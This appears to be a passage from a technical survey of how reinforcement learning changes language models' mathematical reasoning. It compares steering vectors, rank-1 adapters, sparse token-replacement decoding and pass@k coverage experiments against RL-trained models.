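For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, greedy decoding alone raises the result from 11.7% to 21.5%, closing two-thirds of the gap to the 26.4% reached after full training. The researchers suggest that a single vector finds the right mechanism but cannot by itself concentrate the next-token probabilities enough.

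The last-layer vector acts as an opening cue. Since no further layers process it, it can only raise or lower token scores, and in Qwen2.5-Math-7B it mainly raised the score of "To" as the first token. Adding "To" after each prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vector favored "Step", and the effect was smaller. RL training thus produced the same kind of opening that Wang and colleagues found by searching.

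Vectors at other layers are harder to interpret. The one just before the last layer also favoured "To", but later in the answer it favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may keep the model from finishing early. A shift introduced at an early layer became nearly perpendicular to the trained vectors of later layers, so training seems to raise accuracy in different ways at different depths.

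The vectors can also work in related models. Vectors trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain that version got from its own vectors. Vectors trained on the instruction-tuned version gave the base model 38% of the gain from its own. Transfer sometimes lowered accuracy, as it did from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Where transfer works, fine-tuning must have left the useful directions largely in place, much as distillation did with the backtracking direction in Llama.

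### Rank-1 adapters

A fixed vector makes the same change whatever the model is reading. An *adapter* can respond to the text. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two small matrices to a weight matrix. At rank 1, the smallest size, each matrix is a single vector:

W′x = Wx + b(a · x)

The product a · x measures how strongly the input x points in the direction a. The adapter multiplies b by this number and adds the result to the output. Training sets both a and b, so it can connect an existing signal to a new response. Llama-3.1-8B lacked this kind of link for backtracking.

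Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, put a rank-1 adapter on seven weight matrices in each of the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained these 448 adapters on 1,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, and compared the result with training all the weights on the same data:

| Benchmark | Before training | Rank-1 adapters | All weights trained | Recovered gap |
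|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The adapters have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, but that is still several million. The benchmarks are small, and the adapters fall short by three problems on AIME and two questions on GPQA. The starting model was instruction-tuned, so the gap also differs from one that starts at a base model.

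Some adapters responded to recognisable parts of the reasoning, and one was active mainly on the word "Wait". With all the adapters on the attention matrices removed, which move information between tokens, the model was still better than it was before training. Removing the adapters on the other matrices did much more damage. Steering with the learned directions was inconclusive. It had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times the normal magnitude, and the model then tended to write "Wait" often. This resembles the effect of noise on the distilled Llama.

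These adapters recovered far more of a distillation gap than Venhoff and colleagues' category vectors, which recovered about 11%. That supports the explanation that one vector per category was too coarse. However, the two studies measured different gaps, and adapters trained on R1's traces could have learned something new from them.

### Why these are not matches by an untrained model

The model is still trained even though its original weights stay frozen. Adding a fixed vector to a layer's output is the same as giving that layer a bias term, which is an ordinary kind of weight, and a rank-1 adapter changes the weight matrix itself. The information in these new weights comes from training. In the single-layer experiments, each update used 2,048 checked answers, 16 for each of 128 problems. The "To" result is an exception, because the untrained model needs only that token once the word is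 known.

*Label-free steering* (2026) trains about 100,000 bias parameters on a frozen model, rewarding answers that agree with the majority of the model's own attempts. Because it uses no checker or correct answers, it is closer to sharpening, but the bias parameters still adapt to the problems over many updates.

Sinii and colleagues argue that their results show RL amplifying skills the base model already has. Their argument relies on the stated assumption that a steering vector can only amplify existing features, not create new ones. This is plausible but unproven, because a large enough vector can push a hidden state outside the range it reaches on ordinary text, and the later layers may then compute something new.

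The number of trained parameters puts a firmer limit on how much knowledge training could have added. A single vector in Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 3,584 numbers, which at 16 bits each hold at most about 7,000 bytes, or two to three pages of text. That leaves little room for new mathematics, so most of the model's mathematical ability must come from the frozen weights. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) goes much further, with an adapter design that scales down to a single trained parameter. A small parameter count limits changes in behaviour much less. Backtracking may depend on a few numbers that link a signal to a response, and a base model without that link will not backtrack even if it has everything else it needs to do so.

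## Borrowing the RL-trained model's choice at a few tokens

With a steering vector, the base model still chooses every token. Zhang and colleagues tested a decoder, *sparse replacement*, that inserts the RL-trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differ and leaves the rest of the text to the base model. On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, it replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL. They also tested power sampling, a fixed opening and rules for inserting "Wait". Every method had the same prompt and 8,192-token limit, which makes the results easier to compare than those of separate studies.

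### How sparse replacement works

The main experiment uses Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it after 460 steps of GRPO. Each step used eight answers to each of 128 problems, so the whole run took about 470,000 checked answers. To write an answer, the decoder repeats four steps:

1. Both models read the prompt and the text so far.
2. The decoder compares their most likely next tokens.
3. If the tokens differ, this is a disagreement position, and the decoder writes the RL-trained model's token.
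4. If they are the same, the base model samples the next token at temperature 0.6.

The decoder replaces the base model's choice only when the two models have different most likely tokens. Suppose the base model gives "So" a probability of 0.5 and "Wait" 0.3. If the RL-trained model gives "So" 0.3 and "Wait" 0.5, the decoder writes "Wait". If the RL-trained model instead gives "So" 0.9, the decoder samples from the base model, which may still write "Wait".

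One AIME problem asks how many pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives one family of 67 solutions and another of 51. The pair (0, 0) belongs to both, so the answer is 117. The base model failed in all 16 attempts, two of which ended in 118. One sparse-replacement answer also reached 51 + 67 = 118. At that point the base model's most likely next token began a new section heading, while the RL-trained model's was "Wait". The answer continued with a check for overlap, which turned up (0, 0) and corrected the total to 117. Most of the words in the check came from the base model, and the RL-trained model supplied 84 of the answer's 2,085 tokens.

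An average answer contains about 250 replacements. Each becomes part of the text that the base model continues, so it influences the tokens that follow. Sparse-replacement answers average 6,217 tokens, close to the RL-trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248.

Recovery was similar in other tests. It was between 85% and 100% in each of the four AIME years, and 91.7% in a separate, larger run. On MATH-500, sparse replacement recovered 88.6% of the gain for Qwen3-8B and 86.5% for Llama-3.2-3B.

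### Power sampling under the same conditions

Zhang and colleagues ran Karan and Du's original sampler, which rewrites parts of an answer and accepts or rejects each change, with α = 4. These are the pass@1 scores in percent:

| Benchmark | Model | Ordinary sampling | Greedy | Power sampling | Sparse replacement | RL-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 71.10 | 71.80 | 73.45 | 85.25 | 84.37 |
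| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 75.98 | 74.60 | 78.53 | 87.74 | 89.26 |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.15 | 46.80 | 49.65 | 57.50 | 59.27 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B | 10.00 | 16.67 | 9.58 | 23.13 | 23.13 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B | 20.00 | 20.00 | 16.67 | 27.08 | 26.67 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 9.58 | 13.33 | 13.75 | 21.04 | 22.92 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 20.83 | 23.33 | 20.42 | 25.42 | 26.25 |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from RL, far less than the 86% or more that Karan and Du's figures imply. Part of the difference comes from the baseline. Zhang and colleagues sampled the base model at temperature 0.6, which already captures some of the benefit of sharpening, whereas Karan and Du started from temperature 1. For Qwen3-4B, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once in eight runs, compared with 408 for ordinary sampling.

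On AIME, power sampling beat ordinary sampling in only one of the four rows, where it roughly equalled greedy decoding. The share of answers with no final result rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Language models assign high probability to repeated text, so a sampler that favours likely text may also favour loops.

This is a null result for one sampler at one setting. With 16 blocks over 8,192 tokens, each block is 512 tokens long, compared with 192 in the original experiments, so the same ten rewrites per block have to cover much more text. Talwar and colleagues had already given reasons to think the sampler does not reach its target on shorter answers. Zhou and colleagues did measure a small gain on the 2026 AIME with Qwen3-8B-Base, starting from a lower baseline.

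Zhang and colleagues also applied power sampling only where RL was likely to have changed the model's predictions most. They trained a classifier to find these positions from the base model's probabilities. Given one such position and one other, it ranked them correctly about 97% of the time. The sampler still scored 9.84% on the 120 problems, against 10.00% for ordinary sampling, and its pass@16 fell from 30.00% to 24.17%. Apparently, finding where the models differ is much easier than finding the right token for those positions.

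### The opening and the choices after it

All 1,920 sparse-replacement answers on AIME begin with "Alright", the first word the RL-trained model usually writes. To measure what this word contributes, Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to start with it and then let the model write the rest without intervention. Another test used the same opening and disagreement positions as sparse replacement, but wrote the base model's most likely token at those positions instead of sampling.

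| Method | pass@1 | Recovered gap | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% | 30.00% |
| Forced "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% | 35.00% |
| Forced "Alright, I" | 11.61% | 17% | 35.00% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.74% | 51% | 36.67% |
| Sparse replacement | 18.44% | 90.5% | 43.33% |
| RL-trained model | 19.32% | 100% | 40.00% |

After the same opening, the later replacements add 5.2 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.6), more than half of the total gain from RL. Choosing the base model's most likely token at the same positions adds only 1.5 points, so most of the later benefit depends on which token the decoder writes.

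The 35% figure is less certain. Repeated runs of the base model on these problems scored between about 8.2% and 10.26%, and the opening added only 3.2 points. Zhang and colleagues give no interval for this gain, and it halved when they extended the opening with a comma and "I", as the RL-trained model usually does.

Part of the opening's effect may come from getting the model to start answering at all. The base model's most likely first token was "To" for about half of the answers and "Assistant" for 43%. "Assistant" is a label from the prompt's chat format, and the model was continuing the prompt as if it were ordinary text.

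### Why the opening did less than in the cue study

Wang and colleagues had found that a similar opening, "Alright" and a comma, could close the whole gap. Here are their results for two Qwen3 models beside Zhang and colleagues' result:

| | Wang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
| Benchmark | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AIME 2022–2025 |
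| Token limit | 31,744 | 31,744 | 8,192 |
| Base model | 10.1% | about 55% | 10.0% |
| With opening | 30.0% | 71.5% | 13.2% |
| RL-trained model | 26.6% | 75.4% | 19.3% |
| Recovered gap | 121% | 81% | 35% |

Model size probably matters most. Both base models solve about 10% of AIME problems without help, but the opening raised the larger one's score by 20 points and the smaller one's by three. The opening only starts a solution, so the model must still be good enough to finish it.

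Results also depend on the benchmark. For Olmo-3-7B, Wang and colleagues' cue matched RL on MATH-500 but closed only half the gap on AIME 2024. Zhang and colleagues tested the opening only on AIME, where long solutions leave more room for later mistakes. On eight of the hardest problems, the forced "Alright" produced 2 correct answers in 128 attempts, compared with 12 for sparse replacement. But Zhang and colleagues had picked these eight because sparse replacement solved them, and its success rate fell from 9.4% to 3.6% when they drew 256 samples per problem.

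The token limit may also have cut off some long answers after "Alright". This is probably a smaller factor, because Wang and colleagues' cued answers were already ahead when cut off at 1,000 tokens.

The base model's starting scores also differ. The 81% that Wang and colleagues report for Qwen3-4B implies that it scored about 55% on MATH-500 without a cue. Zhang and colleagues got 71.1% from the same model with their own prompt and temperature, almost exactly what Wang and colleagues got after adding the cue. A good set-up can evidently provide much of the same benefit, which leaves less for the opening to add. Zhang and colleagues' RL-trained version of Qwen3-4B was also stronger than Wang and colleagues' version. Because the studies differ in so many ways, we can't tell from them how much each difference contributes.

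### Inserting "Wait" by rule

The RL-trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times. If this habit explained the gain, adding the word to the base model's text should help. Zhang and colleagues tried several rules that do not consult the RL-trained model while the answer is being written:

| Rule | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10.00% | 30.00% |
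| Write "Wait" when the model starts a section heading straight after a formula | 4.48% | 20.83% |
| Write "Re" (as in "Re-examining") at similar points | 4.32% | 10.83% |
| Both rules | 2.29% | 8.33% |
| Make "Re" more likely without forcing it | about 8.5% | 24.17% |

The forced insertions clearly hurt accuracy. A heading after a formula often marks an ordinary step, and a pause there can interrupt reasoning that was going well. Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens. It scored 6.25%, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. Forcing "Wait" after an "Alright" opening lowered accuracy to 0.26%.

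Timing seems to matter, which fits Venhoff and colleagues' view that RL teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has. But the rules were crude, and a trained trigger might do better. Even a well-timed doubt doesn't guarantee a correct answer. One sparse-replacement answer about a rhombus relied on the assumption that the diagonals lay on the coordinate axes. The RL-trained model then inserted "Wait", and the base model generated a question about whether this had to be true. The doubt was justified, but the answer still kept the assumption and was wrong.

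Words like "Wait" also make up a small share of the RL-trained model's replacements. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct answers produced by sparse replacement, all to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. Of the 9,099 replacements that changed the text, 74.7% swapped one ordinary word for another, such as "maybe" for "perhaps", and 11.8% changed mathematical formatting. Opening and pause words made up 2.1%. Many of the replacements were probably irrelevant to the result, and the experiment does not show which ones mattered.

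### Accuracy over 256 attempts

RL usually makes a model's answers more alike. In 16 attempts at a problem, the base model wrote an average of 15.6 different openings (counting the first 300 characters), the RL-trained model 3.2 and sparse replacement 9.7. To see whether the extra variety helps, Zhang and colleagues drew 256 sparse-replacement answers per AIME problem and 512 from each model alone:

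| Model | Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Base model | 10.26% | 31.02% | 61.64% |
| Qwen3-4B | RL-trained model | 19.77% | 39.41% | 61.40% |
| Qwen3-4B | Mixture of whole answers | 19.00% | 38.78% | 61.45% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sparse replacement | 18.98% | 41.69% | 67.50% |
| Qwen3-8B | Base model | 19.77% | 38.64% | 68.33% |
| Qwen3-8B | RL-trained model | 28.32% | 50.10% | 66.82% |
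| Qwen3-8B | Sparse replacement | 27.16% | 51.69% | 72.50% |

The control, a mixture of whole answers, uses the RL-trained model for each attempt with probability 0.92 and the base model otherwise. This gives it nearly the same pass@1 as sparse replacement, but its pass@256 is no better than that of either model alone, so sparse replacement's advantage comes from combining the models within an answer.

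For Qwen3-4B, these are sparse replacement's leads at 256 attempts:

| Compared with | Lead in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| RL-trained model | 6.10 | 0.82 to 11.02 |
| Mixture of whole answers | 6.05 | 0.93 to 10.98 |
| Base model | 5.86 | −0.33 to 10.71 |

Six points on 120 problems is about seven problems. The lead over the RL-trained model is probably real but could be as small as one problem, and the lead over the base model might be due to chance. Changing the RL-trained model's temperature to 0.4 or 0.8 lowered its pass@256, so a poor choice of temperature does not explain the difference. The comparison counts attempts but ignores compute, even though sparse replacement runs two models for every token.

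### How few predictions RL changes

Giving the base and RL-trained models the same text and comparing their predictions shows what RL does more directly than replacing tokens. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sparse but Critical* for Qwen2.5-32B and two RL-trained versions of it. One, SimpleRL, was trained with GRPO. The other was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and lets a single update raise a token's probability further.

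They measured the difference at each position with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

JS(p, q) = ½ · KL(p ‖ m) + ½ · KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q) / 2

Here p and q are the two models' next-token probabilities. The divergence is 0 when p and q are identical and at most ln 2 (about 0.69). It was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more predictions.

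Meng and colleagues then swapped tokens where the divergence exceeded a threshold. In one direction, the base model wrote the answer and the RL-trained model supplied the tokens at those positions. In the other, the RL-trained model wrote and the base model supplied them. The table shows roughly how many changed tokens per answer it took to reach the other model's accuracy:

| RL-trained version | Benchmark | Base model with RL tokens | Tokens changed | RL-trained model with base tokens | Tokens changed |
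|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | AIME 2024 | 8.2% → above 25% | 38 (3.9%) | 25.5% → below 8.3% | 29 (5.0%) |
| SimpleRL | AIME 2025 | 5.3% → above 14% | 13 (1.5%) | 12.7% → below 4% | 31 (4.7%) |
| DAPO | AIME 2024 | 8.2% → above 44% | 280 (7.8%) | 44.8% → below 8.5% | 173 (10.1%) |
| DAPO | AIME 2025 | 5.0% → above 33% | 230 (6.5%) | 32.0% → below 4.5% | 181 (9.9%) |

The stronger model needed more replacements, so the changes become less sparse as the gain grows. Accuracy rose gradually as Meng and colleagues allowed more replacements per answer. The first few helped, but no small group of tokens accounted for the whole effect.

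The rules used by Meng and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues pick different positions. If the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40% and the RL-trained model reverses them, the most likely token changes, but the divergence is only 0.02, below the threshold of 0.03 that Meng and colleagues used for SimpleRL on AIME 2024. If the probabilities go from 95% and 5% to 60% and 40%, the most likely token stays the same, but the divergence is about 0.10. Both rules recover most of the gain, so the result does not depend on one definition of disagreement.

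Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, compared four pairs of smaller models on text that the base model wrote. The two models' top choices differed at about 1% to 4% of positions. At those positions, the RL-trained model's top choice was on average the base model's second choice. Meng and colleagues similarly found the RL-trained model's top choice among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL.

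There are rare exceptions. In Akgül and colleagues' figures, RL promoted a token from outside the base model's top five at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions, although they write that this never happened. In the model pair with the highest rate, these tokens accounted for about 3% of the disagreements between the two models. For DAPO, about 5% of the RL-trained model's top choices at strongly changed positions had a probability below 0.01 in the base model. Meng and colleagues note that these cases may matter, because they were more common in the stronger model.

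In these studies, the changes are also most frequent near the start of an answer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, sparse replacement changed 6.0% of tokens in the first tenth of an answer and about 3% to 4% in the second half. Most changes occur where the base model is uncertain, although Meng and colleagues found that DAPO also overrode some confident predictions.

### What a borrowed token can supply

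The small number of borrowed tokens does not show that RL adds little information, because the RL-trained model reads the answer so far at every step. In an average sparse-replacement answer, it makes more than 6,000 predictions to supply about 250 tokens. The decoder uses these predictions to decide when to keep the base model's token and what to write when it replaces one.

The decoding method can itself guarantee a match with the RL-trained model. In one of Akgül and colleagues' experiments, both models used greedy decoding, and the decoder chose the RL-trained model's top token wherever the two disagreed. It reproduced the RL-trained model's accuracy exactly. Where the models agree, the base model's top token is also the RL-trained model's, so the decoder produces the RL-trained model's own greedy answer, apart from the very rare tokens from outside the top five. The match would therefore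 hold however much the model had learned from RL.

Meng and colleagues' swaps come close to this. They prove that, if KL divergence sets the threshold, the distance between the mixed decoder and the RL-trained model is

KL(mixed ‖ RL-trained) = κ · N

where N is the average number of positions left to the base model and κ is the average KL divergence between the two models at those positions. With N = 1,000 and κ = 0.001, the distance for the whole answer is only 1. When two models already agree almost everywhere, correcting the remaining positions turns one into a close copy of the other. The informative finding is that they agree at so many positions in the first place.

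Zhang and colleagues' decoder is less constrained, since it samples from the base model wherever the two models have the same most likely next token. Its answers are more varied than the RL-trained model's, so it is not simply copying that model.

A larger helper makes the problem with the inference clearer. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, paired Qwen3-0.6B-Base with an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model. They let the larger model write one token wherever the disagreement score was high:

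s = −Σ p_base(v) · log p_reasoning(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. With about 8% of tokens from the larger model, the small model recovered most of the larger model's accuracy and did better than a reasoning-trained model of its own size. The larger model is 13 times as large and surely has abilities that the small one lacks. The same kind of sparse correction therefore works whether or not the base model already had the ability, so its success doesn't show which was the case.

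Shen and colleagues also found that disagreement was concentrated near the start of answers, in planning words, and where the base model was uncertain. The overlap with uncertainty is partly built into the score, which is the base model's entropy plus the KL divergence between the two models, so a position can score highly just because the base model's entropy is high.

The replaced tokens are a better guide to what the RL-trained model supplies. In the problem with two families of solutions, it supplied a pause at the right moment, and the base model did most of the checking. In other answers it supplied content. It changed an impossible 2 to a 4 in a game where a player may remove one or four tokens, and a length of 0 to 6 in a geometry problem. The 38 answers that Zhang and colleagues examined had 202 replacements of numbers, about five per answer, and a single one can decide the result.

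Controls with random tokens show that it matters which token is chosen, but they do not separate the effect of timing from that of content. In Akgül and colleagues' tests, random substitutes from the base model's top 20 tokens did no better than the base model alone and often did worse. Zhang and colleagues tried random candidates on a few of the hardest problems and got 0 correct answers out of 480, compared with 3 when they used the RL-trained model's tokens, but 3 is too few to mean much.

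The RL-trained model mostly picks continuations that the base model already ranks second or third. This is strong evidence that RL did not teach the model new kinds of reasoning steps. It is weaker evidence that the base model could find the solution alone, because a correct answer may require choosing lower-ranked continuations many times in a row.

### Training only where the base model is uncertain

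If RL mostly changes choices at uncertain positions, training might need to target only those positions, with no RL-trained model to copy. Akgül and colleagues tested this with a method they call *ReasonMaxxer*:

1. The base model writes 20 answers to each of 150 problems, and a checker grades them.
2. The method keeps 50 problems with both correct and incorrect answers, which gives 1,000 answers.
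3. It marks the tokens where the base model's next-token entropy exceeds a threshold, usually a few percent of the text.
4. It trains a low-rank adapter to make the marked tokens more likely in correct answers and less likely in incorrect ones, and to leave the base model's predictions unchanged everywhere else.

The training loss is

loss = −Σ A · log p(x_t), over the marked tokens, + 0.2 · KL(p_base ‖ p), over the other tokens

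where A is the answer's score relative to the other answers to its problem, computed as in GRPO. Every marked token in an answer gets the same A, so the method never needs to know which choice led to the mistake.

These are the scores in percent beside the best RL-trained model that Akgül and colleagues evaluated for each starting model. The average covers six mathematics benchmarks:

| Starting model | MATH-500: best RL | MATH-500: ReasonMaxxer | Average: best RL | Average: ReasonMaxxer |
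|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.6 | 50.2 | 28.7 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.2 | 70.6 | 48.5 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 70.6 | 67.4 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.6 | 63.6 | 43.6 | 44.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 21.2 | 31.7 | 5.5 | 8.9 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 53.6 | 66.2 | 35.6 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 37.2 | 47.0 | 20.0 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.6 | 66.0 | 40.6 | 47.6 |

Akgül and colleagues conclude that the method matches or exceeds full RL. Averaged across the benchmarks, it is ahead of the best RL-trained model for six of the eight starting models. On MATH-500, however, it trails for four of the eight, by as much as 8.6 points for Qwen3-4B. Training cost between $4 and $25 per model, compared with estimates from $42 to $103,000 for the RL runs.

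The low cost and small amount of data are impressive, but some of the RL-trained models did suspiciously badly. The RL-trained Qwen3-4B scored 91.6% on GSM8K but 5.0% on the AMC 23 contest, well below its base model's 21.6%. That lowers its average and makes ReasonMaxxer look better. SimpleRL's version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 6.7% on AIME 2024 in these tests, compared with 25.5% in Meng and colleagues' tests. Its base model also scored lower here, at 1.7% compared with 8.2%, so the prompt or sampling settings probably lowered both models' scores.

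ReasonMaxxer is also closer to RL than the label "RL-free" suggests. It uses checked answers and the same scores as GRPO, and it learns from wrong answers as well as correct ones. When trained on correct answers alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 39.8% on MATH-500 instead of 50.2%. ReasonMaxxer differs from GRPO mainly in that the base model writes all its answers before training starts and the updates target only uncertain tokens.

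This experiment is more informative about where the gain comes from than borrowing tokens is, because no stronger model supplies any choices and every training answer comes from the base model. To make gains of this size, the model evidently needs only to learn from the differences between its own correct and incorrect answers. This conclusion does not extend to problems the base model always fails, since the method discards them.

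Stronger RL remains a harder test for ReasonMaxxer. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Meng and colleagues' DAPO run reached 33.6% on AIME 2024, while ReasonMaxxer reached 19.2%. The two studies used different settings, but none of the RL-trained models that ReasonMaxxer matched scored above 19% on that contest.

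## Whether RL solves problems the base model cannot

Most of the matches described so far compare single attempts. If RL only makes the base model's existing solutions more frequent, the base model should solve the same problems given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this by drawing up to 1,024 answers per problem from base models and their RL-trained versions. The base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts, and Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes sampling more efficient without adding solutions. Later experiments found tasks on which the RL-trained model stays ahead even at about a thousand attempts.

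### Up to a thousand attempts per problem

Yue and colleagues mostly compared pairs of models that other groups had already trained:

| Field | Starting model | RL | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters | GRPO on GSM8K and MATH training problems | Six, from GSM8K to AIME 2024 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B; Qwen2.5-32B | Two stronger runs, Oat-Zero and DAPO | AIME 2024 |
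| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 832 steps on 12,000 programming problems | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Code | R1-Distill-14B | DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench |
| Problems with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Geometry problems with diagrams | MathVista, MathVision |

Yue and colleagues gave both models in a pair the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled from both at a temperature of 0.6. They drew 128 answers per problem on easier benchmarks such as MATH-500, and 1,024 on AMC 23 and AIME 2024.

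In mathematics, the RL-trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the Oat-Zero and DAPO models started nearly 30 points ahead but still lost their lead. Results on code and image problems followed the same pattern.

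The two models also solved mostly the same problems. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. On about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, all but one of which the starting model had also solved.

Some kinds of training do raise pass@k. The seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k tested. Yue and colleagues took this as a sign that imitation can teach a model reasoning patterns from a stronger one, while RL stays within what the base model can already do.

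A second argument for that view is weaker. Yue and colleagues found that the base model assigns high probability to the RL-trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two AIME problems with 16 answers each.

### How large the loss of coverage is

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH. They tested it on 821 other problems from the same collection and on MATH-500. These are the scores in percent:

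| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, pass@1 had more than doubled on both benchmarks, but pass@256 had hardly changed. It fell 0.8 points on Omni-MATH, or about seven problems, and rose slightly on MATH-500. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms in this setting. At pass@256, three ended slightly above the base model on the Omni-MATH test, and all six did on MATH-500. For these short runs, coverage is better described as about equal to the base model's than as narrower.

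The loss after 450 steps is clearer, at 5.2 points or about 43 problems. By then, the model had seen each of the 2,000 training problems about 29 times. Since step 150, its pass@1 had risen from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but by only three points on the test problems. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from repeating a small training set.

### Lucky answers and rare answers

At large k, pass@k counts lucky answers as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing uniformly at random has a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries. Models don't guess uniformly, but flawed reasoning can still end in the right number.

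Yue and colleagues checked in two ways whether the models were reaching correct answers by guessing. First, they removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems because Qwen2.5-7B occasionally answered them correctly without any working, and the curves for the other 18 had a similar shape. Second, they read the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model had one for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6.

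Even this check can pass a flawed solution. One of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct is for a problem about how many residents of a town own all four of a list of items. The base model sets up the right equation, but it adds the four totals to get 1,924 instead of 2,024 and later writes 805 where it should have 905. The two errors happen to cancel, giving the correct answer, 73.

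Passing a set of program tests by chance is much harder than guessing a mathematical answer, and the code results looked like the mathematics results. Lucky guessing therefore can't fully explain the base models' recovery.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a model cannot solve a problem because all its sampled answers failed. If 1,024 answers all fail, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the model succeeds less than about 0.3% of the time, and no number of failures would prove that it never succeeds. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) accordingly treats pass rates at large k as a natural but imperfect measure of which problems a model can solve.

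Pass@k also depends on the prompt and the decoder. Wang and colleagues' cue raised Qwen3-14B's pass@16 on AIME 2024. Power sampling beat ordinary sampling at small k on MATH-500, and Zhang and colleagues' sparse replacement beat the RL-trained model at 256 attempts. An RL-trained model's lead at large k might therefore shrink if the base model had a better opening.

The choice of temperature can favour either model. Yue and colleagues found that the base model got worse above temperature 1, while the RL-trained model was fairly stable. They also raised the RL-trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's. This improved the RL-trained model's results a little, but the base model still led at large k.

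### Theorem proving

Formal proofs remove the problem of lucky answers, because a program checks every step. *Rewarding the Unlikely*, whose small-network experiment appeared earlier, ran its main test on proofs in Lean, a formal proof language. The starting model was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, already trained on proofs with supervised learning. GRPO training made one pass through 9,600 theorems with 32 attempts at each, or about 307,000 attempts in all.

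On 200 other theorems, GRPO clearly raised the pass@k success rate for k from 1 to 16. The advantage faded as k grew further, and the starting model did better at large k, up to 512 attempts.

*Rewarding the Unlikely* explains this with a simple calculation. Suppose RL raises the chance of success on every theorem by a fifth:

- If the model proves a theorem half the time, pass@1 rises from 50% to 60%. Pass@512 was already almost 100%.
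- If the model proves a theorem once in 512 attempts, pass@1 hardly changes. Pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%.

Pass@512 therefore improves only if RL raises the probability of correct proofs that the model writes very rarely. But among the correct proofs in each group, GRPO usually raised the probability of the most likely ones and almost never that of the rarest.

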